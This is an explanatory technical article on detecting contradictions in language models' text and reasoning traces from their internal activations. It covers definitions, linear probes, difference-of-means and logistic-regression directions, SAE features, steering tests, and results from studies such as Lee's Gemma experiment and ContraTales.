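# Detecting contradictions in language model reasoning from internal activations

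## What counts as a contradiction, and what is an activation signal?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its text can be fluent and still contain a contradiction, which is a pair of claims that cannot both be true. For example, it might say that a meeting starts at noon and, two paragraphs later, that it starts at one. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the two passages. Researchers have also begun to look for contradictions in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They want to know whether they can detect a contradiction from these numbers even when nothing in the text acknowledges it.

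The question matters in practice because many current models write a long step-by-step reasoning trace before they answer, and few people read all of it. A detector that worked on activations could run while the model writes. To build one, researchers need examples labelled as contradictory or consistent, but few studies label contradiction itself. More often they label falsehoods, mistakes, or disagreements between two sources, and a detector that has learned to spot one of these may not detect the others.

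### Claims that cannot all be true

Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true at the same time and in the same respect. A single compound claim is contradictory when its parts exclude each other in this way. The clause about time and respect goes back to Aristotle. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) wrote pairs of test sentences for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and one pair shows why the clause matters. The first sentence describes an object as "entirely red and not red at the same time and in the same respect", and the second describes an object as "red on one side and not red on the other". Both contain "red" and "not red", but only the first describes an impossible object. Two sentences that are worded similarly but differ in the property under study form a minimal pair.

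If two claims contradict each other, at least one of them is false, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one. In an example from LibreTexts' *Recognizing Inconsistency and Contradiction*, one speaker claims that everyone left the room and another claims that a certain woman is still in it. A false claim doesn't always contradict the text around it. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is false, but the rest of the paragraph it appears in may agree with it.

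A plain contradiction is false, but a paradox such as "This sentence is false" has no stable truth value, because it is false if it is true and true if it is false. Lee uses "paradox" only for apparent contradictions that arise from self-reference, circularity, infinity or a system of rules. Implausible claims need not be contradictory either. A judge riding a llama to court is improbable, but the description is consistent. Even a woman walking through a brick wall violates only the laws of nature. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) sorts events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, and none of these labels means the same as "contradictory".

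A reasoning trace that computes 17 × 6 as 112 and uses 112 through to the answer is wrong but consistent. A logician could object that 17 × 6 cannot equal 112, so any set of claims that includes this equation is unsatisfiable. Annotators avoid this problem by requiring two separate passages that conflict with each other. If the next line of the trace reads "No, 17 × 6 is 102", that line revises the first claim, so no contradiction remains.

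Researchers who work with everyday prose often relax the strict definition and accept pairs of statements that are very unlikely to both be true. *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules* (2023) gives "Al-zarqawi was Palestinian" and "Al-zarqawi was Jordanian" as a contradiction that rests on world knowledge, even though a man can be both.

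### A rule for annotators

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give an unusually exact rule for what counts as a contradiction. They collected 2,415 questions about images and had a second language model, the judge, check each answer for four faults, including logical contradiction. To mark a contradiction, the judge must point to two specific passages that are incompatible and concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions and measurement convention. The answer must also keep both, without withdrawing either or offering them as alternatives.

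One of their positive cases is an answer that gives the number of circles in an image as six and then lists three on the left and four on the right. Another calls a block in a sliding puzzle horizontal and later tells the user to move the same block as a vertical one. The exclusions matter just as much:

- An answer that dates a vessel to "possibly late Shang" and adds that early Western Zhou cannot be ruled out is hedging between two dates, and it asserts neither.
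- An answer may place an object on the left as the observer sees it and on the right relative to the way the object faces, because the two claims hold under different conditions.
- Wavering between candidates does not count if the answer finally picks one.
- A single wrong answer does not count, however wrong it is.

The rule covers only the answer that the user receives. Wang and colleagues exclude any reasoning that a model returns separately, and if deliberation appears in the answer, the judge counts its reversals as a separate fault. Reversals are normal in a reasoning trace, so labeling one requires dropping that separate fault and checking only whether the trace ever withdraws the earlier claim. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) score traces in *AbductionBench*, with separate measures for "backtracking" and "unresolved contradiction". They add that both measures describe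 the reasoning a model writes, not its hidden computation.

Other researchers define contradiction much more loosely. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations, includes a fault called self-contradiction. A model can commit it by changing the emphasis or by shifting a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". A primary factor can be one of several, so many of these cases would be consistent under the strict rule, and a detector would be wrong to flag them.

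Even with a strict rule, the labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human annotators on 2,500 responses. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. The judges scored 56.1% to 62.5% on contradiction, compared with 90.2% to 95.3% on leaked deliberation. Earlier judges had disagreed on about three in ten of these responses, so the scores may understate performance on ordinary answers.

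People also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, showed each chatbot reply to three workers. When at least one worker saw a contradiction in a model-written reply, the other two agreed in 30.4% of cases, compared with 78.4% for human-written contradictions. In one reply, a speaker who has just had a job interview thinks it went well because the company called back "to set up an interview". This is a contradiction unless the speaker means a second interview. A detector for language models will mostly be used on model-written contradictions, which people label less consistently.

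### Where the two claims sit

A model can contradict itself within a single statement. Sato and colleagues found that OPT-66B replied that it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never been to. They sampled 50 contradictory replies from each of eight models, and in seven of the samples, at least four replies contained this kind of contradiction. A sample of 200 human-written contradictions had none of this kind.

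Often the contradictory claims are further apart. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) introduces ContraTales, a set of short stories whose first sentence states a fact, such as "Jack had been bald for 10 years". Several neutral sentences follow, and the last sentence is either consistent with the fact or contradicts it, for instance by having Jack comb his hair. A detector has to connect the last sentence to the first.

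Two steps in a reasoning trace may contradict each other, as when a geometry solution uses one base area early on and a different one later. The final answer may also contradict the trace. Wang and colleagues describe a derivation that obtains x = 3, checks it by substitution, and then gives x = 5 as the final answer.

In the last case, the text contains only one of the two conflicting claims. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the claim it contradicts is found only in what the model learned during training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they use the same term when two sources within a prompt disagree. Sato and colleagues deliberately left conflicts with world facts out of their data and labelled only conflicts with the conversation. The difference matters for detection because a reader who has only the text can find a contradiction within it but needs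 outside knowledge to notice that the tower is in the wrong city.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers, which gives 35 vectors per token, including the starting one. Lee kept the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer, where they can carry information from everything earlier in the prompt.

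A list of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is an axis through that space. *Is This Just Fantasy?* compares the activations of sentences from neighbouring categories, such as probable and improbable, takes the difference as an axis, and measures how far along it other sentences fall. Position on the probable–improbable axis agreed closely with people's ratings of how likely the events were. The improbable–impossible axis also correlated with whether a sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical, so an axis named after one property can track several. In Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the researcher Lepori likens what such work decodes to the "brain state" of the machine, which is a fair comparison as long as we don't assume that every axis is a thought.

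A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the most common kind, a truth probe, which learns from statements labelled true or false and then judges new statements from the model's internal states alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model may not use that information for its predictions.

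An activation signal for contradiction is therefore any quantity computed from these vectors that reliably differs between contradictory and consistent text. Such a quantity may not track contradiction itself, and Lee warns that a direction can predict a label without being the concept that the label names.

### Inconsistent text, inconsistent model, inconsistent probe

An internal response to a contradictory text does not imply that the model is confused. When Gemma reads the sentence about the red and not-red object, it is processing someone else's claim. A model has inconsistent beliefs, by contrast, when it treats both a claim and its negation as true, which can happen even if no single conversation contains a contradiction. For example, it might answer yes when one user asks whether a bridge is open and yes when another asks whether the same bridge is closed.

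Suppose that a truth probe gives "The bridge is open" a score of 0.8 and "The bridge is not open" a score of 0.7. These scores are inconsistent as probabilities, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. The model's beliefs may conflict, or the probe may be at fault. When scores break the laws of probability, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) leaves open whether the model has no beliefs about the claims or the probes missed the right signal. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) treats it as an assumption that such probes approximately recover a model's degrees of belief, and finds that the directions they use are sensitive to context. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

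Coherent scores are also weak evidence of belief. Suppose a probe gave 1 to every sentence without the word "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Its scores for a claim and its negation would sum to 1, as probability theory requires, but they wouldn't depend on whether the claim was true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that many internal structures will satisfy probabilistic coherence, so coherence alone cannot identify a belief. Researchers need further evidence, such as evidence that the representation is accurate and that the model uses it.

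### Measures of detection

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of contradictory cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-contradictory cases that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on contradictory cases and its accuracy on non-contradictory cases. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random contradictory case a higher score than a random non-contradictory one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

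Balanced accuracy is useful when one class outnumbers the other. Lee asked Gemma to classify 85 statements, 17 of them coherent and 68 not (the 68 included paradoxes and open philosophical puzzles as well as contradictions). The model's own answers were correct for 92.6% of the incoherent statements but only 41.2% of the coherent ones, a false positive rate of nearly 59%. Ordinary accuracy was 82.4%, though calling every statement incoherent would have scored 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates for the two classes, was 0.67.

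### Hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a statement. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2023), a study of teenagers tutoring each other in algebra, uses a distinction from linguistics between two types of hedge. Propositional hedges, or approximators, make the content less precise, so "You are kind of wrong" claims less than "You are wrong". Relational hedges, or shields, leave the content unchanged but weaken the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think that you are wrong".

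"Kind of" and "I think" affect contradictions differently. "The wall is kind of red and kind of not red" may fairly describe a brownish wall, because "kind of" blurs the content enough to remove the clash. "I think the wall is red" and "I think the wall is not red" still have incompatible contents, and a speaker who meant both at once would hold inconsistent beliefs. But "possibly red" and "possibly not red" are compatible, since each allows for the other.

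Word lists are a crude way to find hedges. The phrase "I think that" softens the instruction in "I think that you have to add x to both sides" but does very little to soften "I think that you are an idiot." When Raphalen and colleagues rechecked their data, they had to remove "I would kill you!" from the hedges, where it had been included because it contains "would". The tutors in the data also often hedged to spare a classmate embarrassment, even when they were sure of the algebra.

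## How is a contradiction detector built from activations?

Most activation detectors are small classifiers. Researchers write texts that are either contradictory or consistent, run a language model on them, save some of the vectors it computes, called activations, and fit a formula that turns each vector into a score. The detector flags any text whose score passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that running such a detector takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The choice of texts and tests matters at least as much as the formula.

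### Matched texts

Each contradictory text needs a consistent partner that closely resembles it. Take the story in which Jack has been bald for ten years and then combs his hair. If only the contradictory stories mention baldness, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy by detecting the word "bald". Crossing two openings with two endings blocks this shortcut:

| Opening | Jack combs his hair | The sun burns Jack's bald head |
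|---|---|---|
| Jack has been bald for ten years | contradictory | consistent |
| Jack has had long hair for ten years | consistent | contradictory |

Each opening and each ending now appears under both labels, so neither alone predicts the label. No weighted sum of "the opening mentions baldness" and "the ending mentions baldness" separates the labels either. A linear probe can succeed only if the model's layers have combined the two sentences. Even if it succeeds, the probe may be detecting repeated words rather than contradiction, because the consistent stories repeat a word ("bald" or "hair") and the contradictory ones don't.

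*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes Lee's experiment on Gemma 3 4B step by step. The experiment uses 85 statements in 17 families, each with one coherent statement and four incoherent ones. Some of the incoherent statements are not contradictions, so a probe trained on them learns a broader label than contradiction.

### Choosing a layer and fitting a direction

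Lee fitted 35 classifiers, one for Gemma's starting vector and one for each of its layers. The best of 35 scores is likely to be too high, because some layer will do well by luck. Lee therefore shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times at the best layer, to see how often shuffled labels scored as well as the real ones, and multiplied the resulting P value by 35. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) instead fixed a layer at about 44% of each model's depth before they began. They probed for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could reach a correct answer. When they later compared ten depths, no layer beat the chosen one by more than 0.004 in average AUROC.

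The simplest direction is the difference of means. It is the average vector of the contradictory texts minus the average vector of the consistent ones:

d = μ(contradictory) − μ(consistent)

The score of a new vector h is its dot product with d, a weighted sum in which the numbers in d are the weights:

score(h) = d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ

Logistic regression instead searches for weights w and a constant b, and computes

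p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the contradictory texts and close to 0 for the consistent ones. Logistic regression uses every training example, while the difference of means depends only on the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) converts the mean-difference score into a probability by keeping d and fitting only the constant b.

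Logistic regression can easily overfit when there are few texts. With 2,560 weights and 85 texts, there is almost always a direction that splits the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, as Lee did, but the direction can still depend heavily on the sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits its training topics in half and compares the directions from each half, on a scale where 1 means identical. For English texts in one model, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. For Yoruba texts in the same model, it was close to zero with either method. The ranking of the two methods might change with another layer or penalty.

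### Threshold and test

Researchers choose the threshold on validation texts that they don't use to fit the direction or run the final test. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks for methods that analyse reasoning traces. For each yes-or-no task, they tried 99 thresholds on validation data and used the best one unchanged in all later tests, including those on unfamiliar kinds of data. Kramár and colleagues also drew their validation and test texts from different distributions, so that the threshold couldn't fit features specific to the test set.

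The test should use families that the classifier has never seen. If one version of Jack's story is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier may do well by recognising the story. Lee kept each family whole when dividing the data into five parts, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, in rotation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) classifies the vectors of individual tokens in reasoning traces. It keeps all the vectors from one question together because vectors from the same trace are strongly correlated.

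A text baseline is tested the same way. Lee trained one on token count and others on TF-IDF features, which count words or short strings of characters and give more weight to the rarer ones. If a baseline detects contradictions as well as the probe does, the activations have added nothing.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first rises when claims conflict, and the second rises with the number of negations, such as "not". The values in this table are invented.

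| Text | Vector | Score with (2, 2) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory text A | (3, 4) | 14 | 3 |
| Contradictory text B | (3, 2) | 10 | 3 |
| Consistent text C | (1, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Consistent text D | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| New consistent text | (1, 4) | 10 | 1 |

Texts A to D are the training set. The contradictory pair averages (3, 3) and the consistent pair averages (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). Suppose the best threshold on the validation texts is 8, which also classifies all four training texts correctly. The new text is "The door is not locked, not bolted and not even shut." It is consistent, but its negations raise its score to 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 10, so the detector flags it. The contradictory training texts had more negations on average, so the direction responds to negation as well as conflict.

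On the same four points, logistic regression with a very weak penalty would find a direction close to (1, 0), because that direction leaves the widest gap between the classes. With a threshold of 2, the new text scores 1, so the detector does not flag it. This works because texts B and C have the same amount of negation but different labels. If both contradictory texts had been at (3, 3) and both consistent ones at (1, 1), logistic regression would have found the same direction as the difference of means. Both detectors would then have flagged the new text, and only better training texts could have prevented that.

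### When the two directions differ

The methods disagree when texts with the same label vary more along some directions than along others. In the example, they vary in negation but not in conflict. A classical method, Fisher's linear discriminant, corrects the difference of means for this spread:

w = Σ⁻¹d

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vector vary together among texts with the same label. If the spread is equal in all directions, the correction does not change the direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression also finds the corrected direction, given unlimited data and the same spread in both classes.

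Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker use (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller one strengthens the correction. For the four invented points, λ = 0.5 gives a direction proportional to (3, 1). The new text then scores 7, just below 8, the midpoint between the class averages.

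The direction that best classifies contradictions can differ from the direction in which contradiction changes the activations. In an example similar to one Marks and Tegmark describe, contradiction shifts a vector by (2, 0), and formal wording, which is equally common in both classes, shifts it by (1, 1). The difference of means is (2, 0), the change that contradiction makes. A classifier does better with (1, −1), because the effect of formal wording then cancels out, but contradiction never moves a vector in that direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction that is easiest to read a "filter" and the direction of the actual change a "pattern". Schouten and Bloem (2025) draw the same distinction in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* when they analyze contrast-consistent search, a method for finding directions without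 labels.

The choice of method can also change which layer looks best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) predicts the outcome of conflicts between instructions from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.81 at layer 14 for the difference of means, 0.92 at layer 20 for logistic regression, and 0.97 at layer 26 for the covariance-corrected direction.

### Which token to read

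A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector for "bald" at the start of Jack's story cannot reflect that he later combs his hair. A contradiction between two sentences can therefore appear in the activations only at or after the second sentence.

If two stories are identical up to their last sentence, their activations are also identical up to that point, so a detector cannot distinguish them until then. If the openings differ, researchers can check whether the detector separates the stories before the last sentence. If it does, it is responding to something other than the contradiction.

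The signal may not appear at the first word that completes the contradiction. Marks and Tegmark looked for the tokens that carry the truth of a statement by giving LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asking whether they were true. They replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the answer shifted. The replacements affected the answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the prompt. They used the vector at the full stop for their probes because vectors at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

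The end of the second claim is a natural place to look for a contradiction. Vectors from the end of a prompt that asks for a verdict are harder to interpret, because Marks and Tegmark found that they directly encode the answer the model is about to give. Lee's vectors come from the end of such prompts, so they may reflect the upcoming answer as well as the statement.

A model may withdraw a claim later in its reasoning trace. Suppose it derives x = 3, then writes x = 5, and corrects itself a few lines later. A detector that reads the activation vector right after "x = 5" may flag a contradiction that the model later resolves. Reading the vector at the end of the trace allows for the correction, but the signal from an unresolved contradiction may have faded by then.

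### Scoring a whole trace

If nobody knows where the second claim is, the detector has to examine many tokens. The simplest way is to score every token with the same direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) displays such scores as a heatmap over the text. A heatmap might mark where a contradiction becomes detectable, but it wouldn't identify the earlier claim. A researcher could look for that claim by deleting earlier sentences one at a time and checking which deletion lowers the score.

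To judge the whole trace, the detector must combine the token scores. Averaging can hide a contradiction that affects only a few tokens. If a contradiction raises the score by 5 on ten tokens of a 2,000-token trace, the average rises by only 0.025. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which tracks concepts such as ambition through stories, also finds that averaging over unrelated tokens obscures those concepts. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long traces. If each token in a consistent 2,000-token trace had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the detector would wrongly flag the trace about 86% of the time.

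Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form, the detector computes

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ).

Training sets both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines how far that token raises or lowers the score. The weights aⱼ sum to 1. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling can recover information that no single token's vector retains. But the pooling step only adds up scores for separate tokens and does not compare claims. When one token's vector encodes "noon" and another's encodes "one o'clock", the detector can respond to the contradiction only if some vector already encodes it.

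Learned weights can also work poorly on long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that attention probes flagged too many harmless long prompts. Taking the maximum score over tokens gave better results. Another of their designs computes a weighted average of the scores within each ten-token window and takes the highest average.

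The best way to read a trace depends on the task. Sadeghi and Becker found that using the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking a maximum over tokens. Ivanova and colleagues compared last-token, attention and SAE probes on reasoning traces. No method was best in every case, and none of the tasks involved contradiction. TF-IDF, which uses only the text, was among the stronger methods on unfamiliar data.

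### Using SAE features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The SAE Lee used turns Gemma's 2,560 numbers into 16,384 non-negative feature values. The detector then computes a weighted sum of these values instead of the original numbers. For a whole trace, Ivanova and colleagues take each feature's highest value across all tokens, keep the features that correlate best with the label, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

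The advantage of SAE features is that researchers can inspect them. If the detector relies on a feature, they can look up the texts that activate it most and see whether these are contradictions or just sentences full of negations. But an SAE learns its features without contradiction labels, so it may not have a feature for contradiction. With 16,384 features and only 85 statements, some features will also match the labels by chance. Lee selected features using the same statements the study then displayed them on, so the study reports no P values for that step.

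### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can succeed even if the information it detects has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. In the formulas below, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and a sets the strength of the change.

- Adding a direction replaces h with h + au.
- Removing it replaces h with h − (u · h)u, so that nothing remains along that direction.
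- Patching replaces h with a vector from another run of the model.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can rely on features that don't affect the model's next token. The study traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the score almost unchanged. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score changed the next token in 25% of cases. A feature with no effect on the next token might still affect later ones.

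Probes with similar accuracy can also have very different effects on the output. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction trained on statements about cities scored 0.77, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. A direction that separated probable from improbable text scored 0.70 in the 13B model, although it was a poor truth detector on many datasets. This may be because the true statements in this test were mostly also probable text. Changing the output therefore does not prove that a direction represents the property it is named after.

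Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for changing the output was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

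Patching can test a single moment in a reasoning trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas took vectors from a trace and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, an average of 17% of the vectors led to the correct answer. They then built a direction for each question from the vectors that had worked and those that had not, which raised accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. This required knowing the correct answers in advance. When they averaged the directions over a task, the improvement vanished, so an effect found on one example may not carry over to others.

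A researcher could patch the vector at the end of Jack's contradictory story into the consistent version and ask the model whether the story makes sense. If the answer changes, the model uses something in that vector to answer the question. The vector also carries other information about the ending, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with two different endings that are both consistent. The researcher could then test whether the same information affects ordinary reasoning by removing the direction while the model writes a trace and counting how often it still corrects its own contradictions.

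## Do activations separate contradictory from consistent text that a model reads?

In the few experiments on this question, probes distinguish contradictory from consistent text better than chance, but it is much less certain that they do so by detecting contradiction. The experiments label different things, including philosophical puzzles, stories with endings that don't fit, and passages that disagree with what a model learned in training. In all of them, the model reads text that someone else supplied. A conflict that arises in the model's own reasoning may produce different activations.

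### Puzzling statements

Lee's experiment comes closest to a direct test. Gemma 3 4B read 85 statements and had to label each one coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. An underdetermined statement, such as the claim that a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, raises an open question without contradicting itself. The probe had an easier task, because it only had to tell the coherent statements from the rest.

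The probe's balanced accuracy on families of statements not seen in training rose from 0.50 at the starting vector to 0.69 at layer 12, peaked at 0.79 at layer 18, and was still 0.76 at the last layer. Classifiers based on token count alone, words, and strings of characters scored 0.54, 0.49 and 0.52, respectively. The shuffled-label test gave a P value of 0.018 after correction for the 35 depths. The starting score of 0.50 is uninformative because chat prompts normally end with the same token, and before the first layer the vector for that token can't depend on the statement.

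So the activations carry some information about coherence that length and vocabulary do not. This may not be information about contradiction, because the incoherent group consisted of 24 contradictions, 32 paradoxes and 12 underdetermined statements. A detector that flagged all the paradoxes and underdetermined statements, but no contradictions or coherent statements, would catch 44 of the 68 incoherent statements (65%) and have a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The probe's pooled score was 0.79, which it could have reached without detecting a single contradiction.

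Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for a puzzle, and every puzzle counted as incoherent. For example, the control for a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle is "A square is drawn inside a circle." Many of the puzzles are famous, such as the barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, and they probably appeared often in Gemma's training data. A probe could therefore do well by recognising famous puzzles. Holding out whole families wouldn't prevent this, since the held-out puzzles are famous too. Lee acknowledges that the word counts' near-chance scores reduce this concern but don't remove it. There are also only 17 coherent statements, so classifying one differently changes balanced accuracy by about three percentage points.

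A second probe predicted Gemma's verdict (coherent or not) instead of the correct label. It did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 at layer 17. This figure is uncertain because Gemma labeled only 12 of the 85 statements coherent, and scores on the five test groups ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that activations taken just before a model answers reflect the answer it is about to give.

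The first probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 for Gemma's answers. Some of this gap may only reflect different thresholds for rejecting a statement, so the full gap can't be taken as evidence that Gemma's activations hold information missing from its answers. Gemma rejected more than half of the coherent statements, while the probe's training gave the two classes equal weight. With the same information and a threshold that rejected fewer statements, Gemma could have scored higher.

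Neither Gemma's answers nor its activations distinguished contradictions as a separate category. Gemma answered "paradox" for 58 of the 85 statements, including half of the contradictions. When Lee plotted the activations along their two main axes of variation, the contradictions were scattered among the other statements. The SAE analysis found two candidate features for contradiction, but both were active on nearly every prompt, and only the strength of their activation varied.

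The 85 statements had no category for ordinary falsehoods such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", so the experiment can't show whether Gemma's activations distinguish a contradiction from an ordinary falsehood. Lee's printed examples of contradictions are also single statements, each impossible on its own. A probe that detected them might still miss a contradiction between two claims that are each possible, such as a meeting that starts at noon in one paragraph and at 1 p.m. in another.

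Lee studied a single small model. According to Brown University, Lepori and colleagues compared commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences in several models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, but none of those categories is contradiction.

### Stories that end in a contradiction

*A Single Direction of Truth* uses its ContraTales stories, such as the one about bald Jack, to test the detection of contradictions between separate sentences. A language model called the observer reads the whole story, and a linear probe reads the observer's residual stream at the final full stop. The observer doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so the method would also work on text from a model whose activations are available only to the company that runs it.

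On ContraTales, the probe had an F1 of 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B as the observer, and a layer-by-layer comparison gave 0.84 for the larger Gemma-2-27B. The same method scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries, but those scores are for detecting unsupported details rather than contradictions. To make the bad summaries, a GPT-4.1 model replaced a sentence with one that included a made-up detail. If an article never mentions a minister's tie, a summary that says the tie was blue adds an unsupported detail but doesn't contradict the article.

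F1 scores are hard to read without a point of comparison. Each story has one consistent and one contradictory ending, so about half of the test cases should be contradictory. A detector that flagged all of them would find every contradiction, half of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.67. The probe's 0.75 is an improvement on that, but a modest one. The simpler methods did no better than this crude detector:

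| Method | What it measures | F1 on ContraTales |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | position along a learned direction in the residual stream | 0.75 |
| Lexical overlap | share of short word sequences in the ending that are new to the story | 0.66 |
| Entity verification | share of names in the ending that are new to the story | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens | attention to the story compared with attention to the ending itself | 0.48 |

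A coin toss would score about 0.50.

### Why the contradictions were harder to detect

A detector can respond to an invented detail because it is new to the text, but a contradiction can consist entirely of material that is already there. One story says near the beginning that Daniel can't swim and ends with him swimming laps. Daniel, the pool and the verb have all appeared earlier, and the ending is wrong only because it conflicts with that one sentence.

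A side analysis in *A Single Direction of Truth* supports this explanation. The researchers computed 35 hand-designed features from Gemma-2-27B and other tools, and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to find the bad sentences. Counts of new names and new three-word sequences mattered less for ContraTales than for the news, while the ending's peak attention to any one passage of the source mattered more. That makes sense if the model has to link Daniel's laps to a particular earlier sentence. Lookback Lens may have done poorly because it averages attention over the whole story, which dilutes that link. However, the linear probe may rely on different features from the random forest.

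Some stories also require an inference. In one, Sarah is allergic to peanuts but eats a PB&J sandwich at the end. Recognizing the contradiction requires knowing that the sandwich contains peanut butter.

The labels may also be part of the problem. The paper describes ContraTales as purely logical contradictions, but only one of the four example stories it prints would meet the strict definition.

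| Fact | "Contradictory" ending | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Jack has been bald for ten years | He is going to the barber for a haircut | Yes, many bald men have hair at the sides |
| Sarah is allergic to peanuts | She eats a PB&J sandwich | Yes, though it would be unwise |
| Daniel can't swim | He swims laps before a race | No |
| Laura doesn't own a smartphone | She sends a text to book a table | Yes, any mobile phone will do |

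Four examples out of 2,000 may not be typical. If they are typical, a probe that detected only strict contradictions would miss many of the positive cases and get a low F1, while a probe with a high F1 would be detecting surprising behaviour.

Further training improved detection. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B for two passes over 1,000 consistent endings and no contradictory ones, then fitted a new probe. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89, and two smaller observers also improved. The researchers conclude that training on the stories sharpens the model's internal distinction between supported and unsupported statements. The model may also have become familiar with how o4-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote the endings, phrases consistent ones, so that the contradictory endings stood out as unfamiliar. Consistent endings by a different writer would help decide between these explanations.

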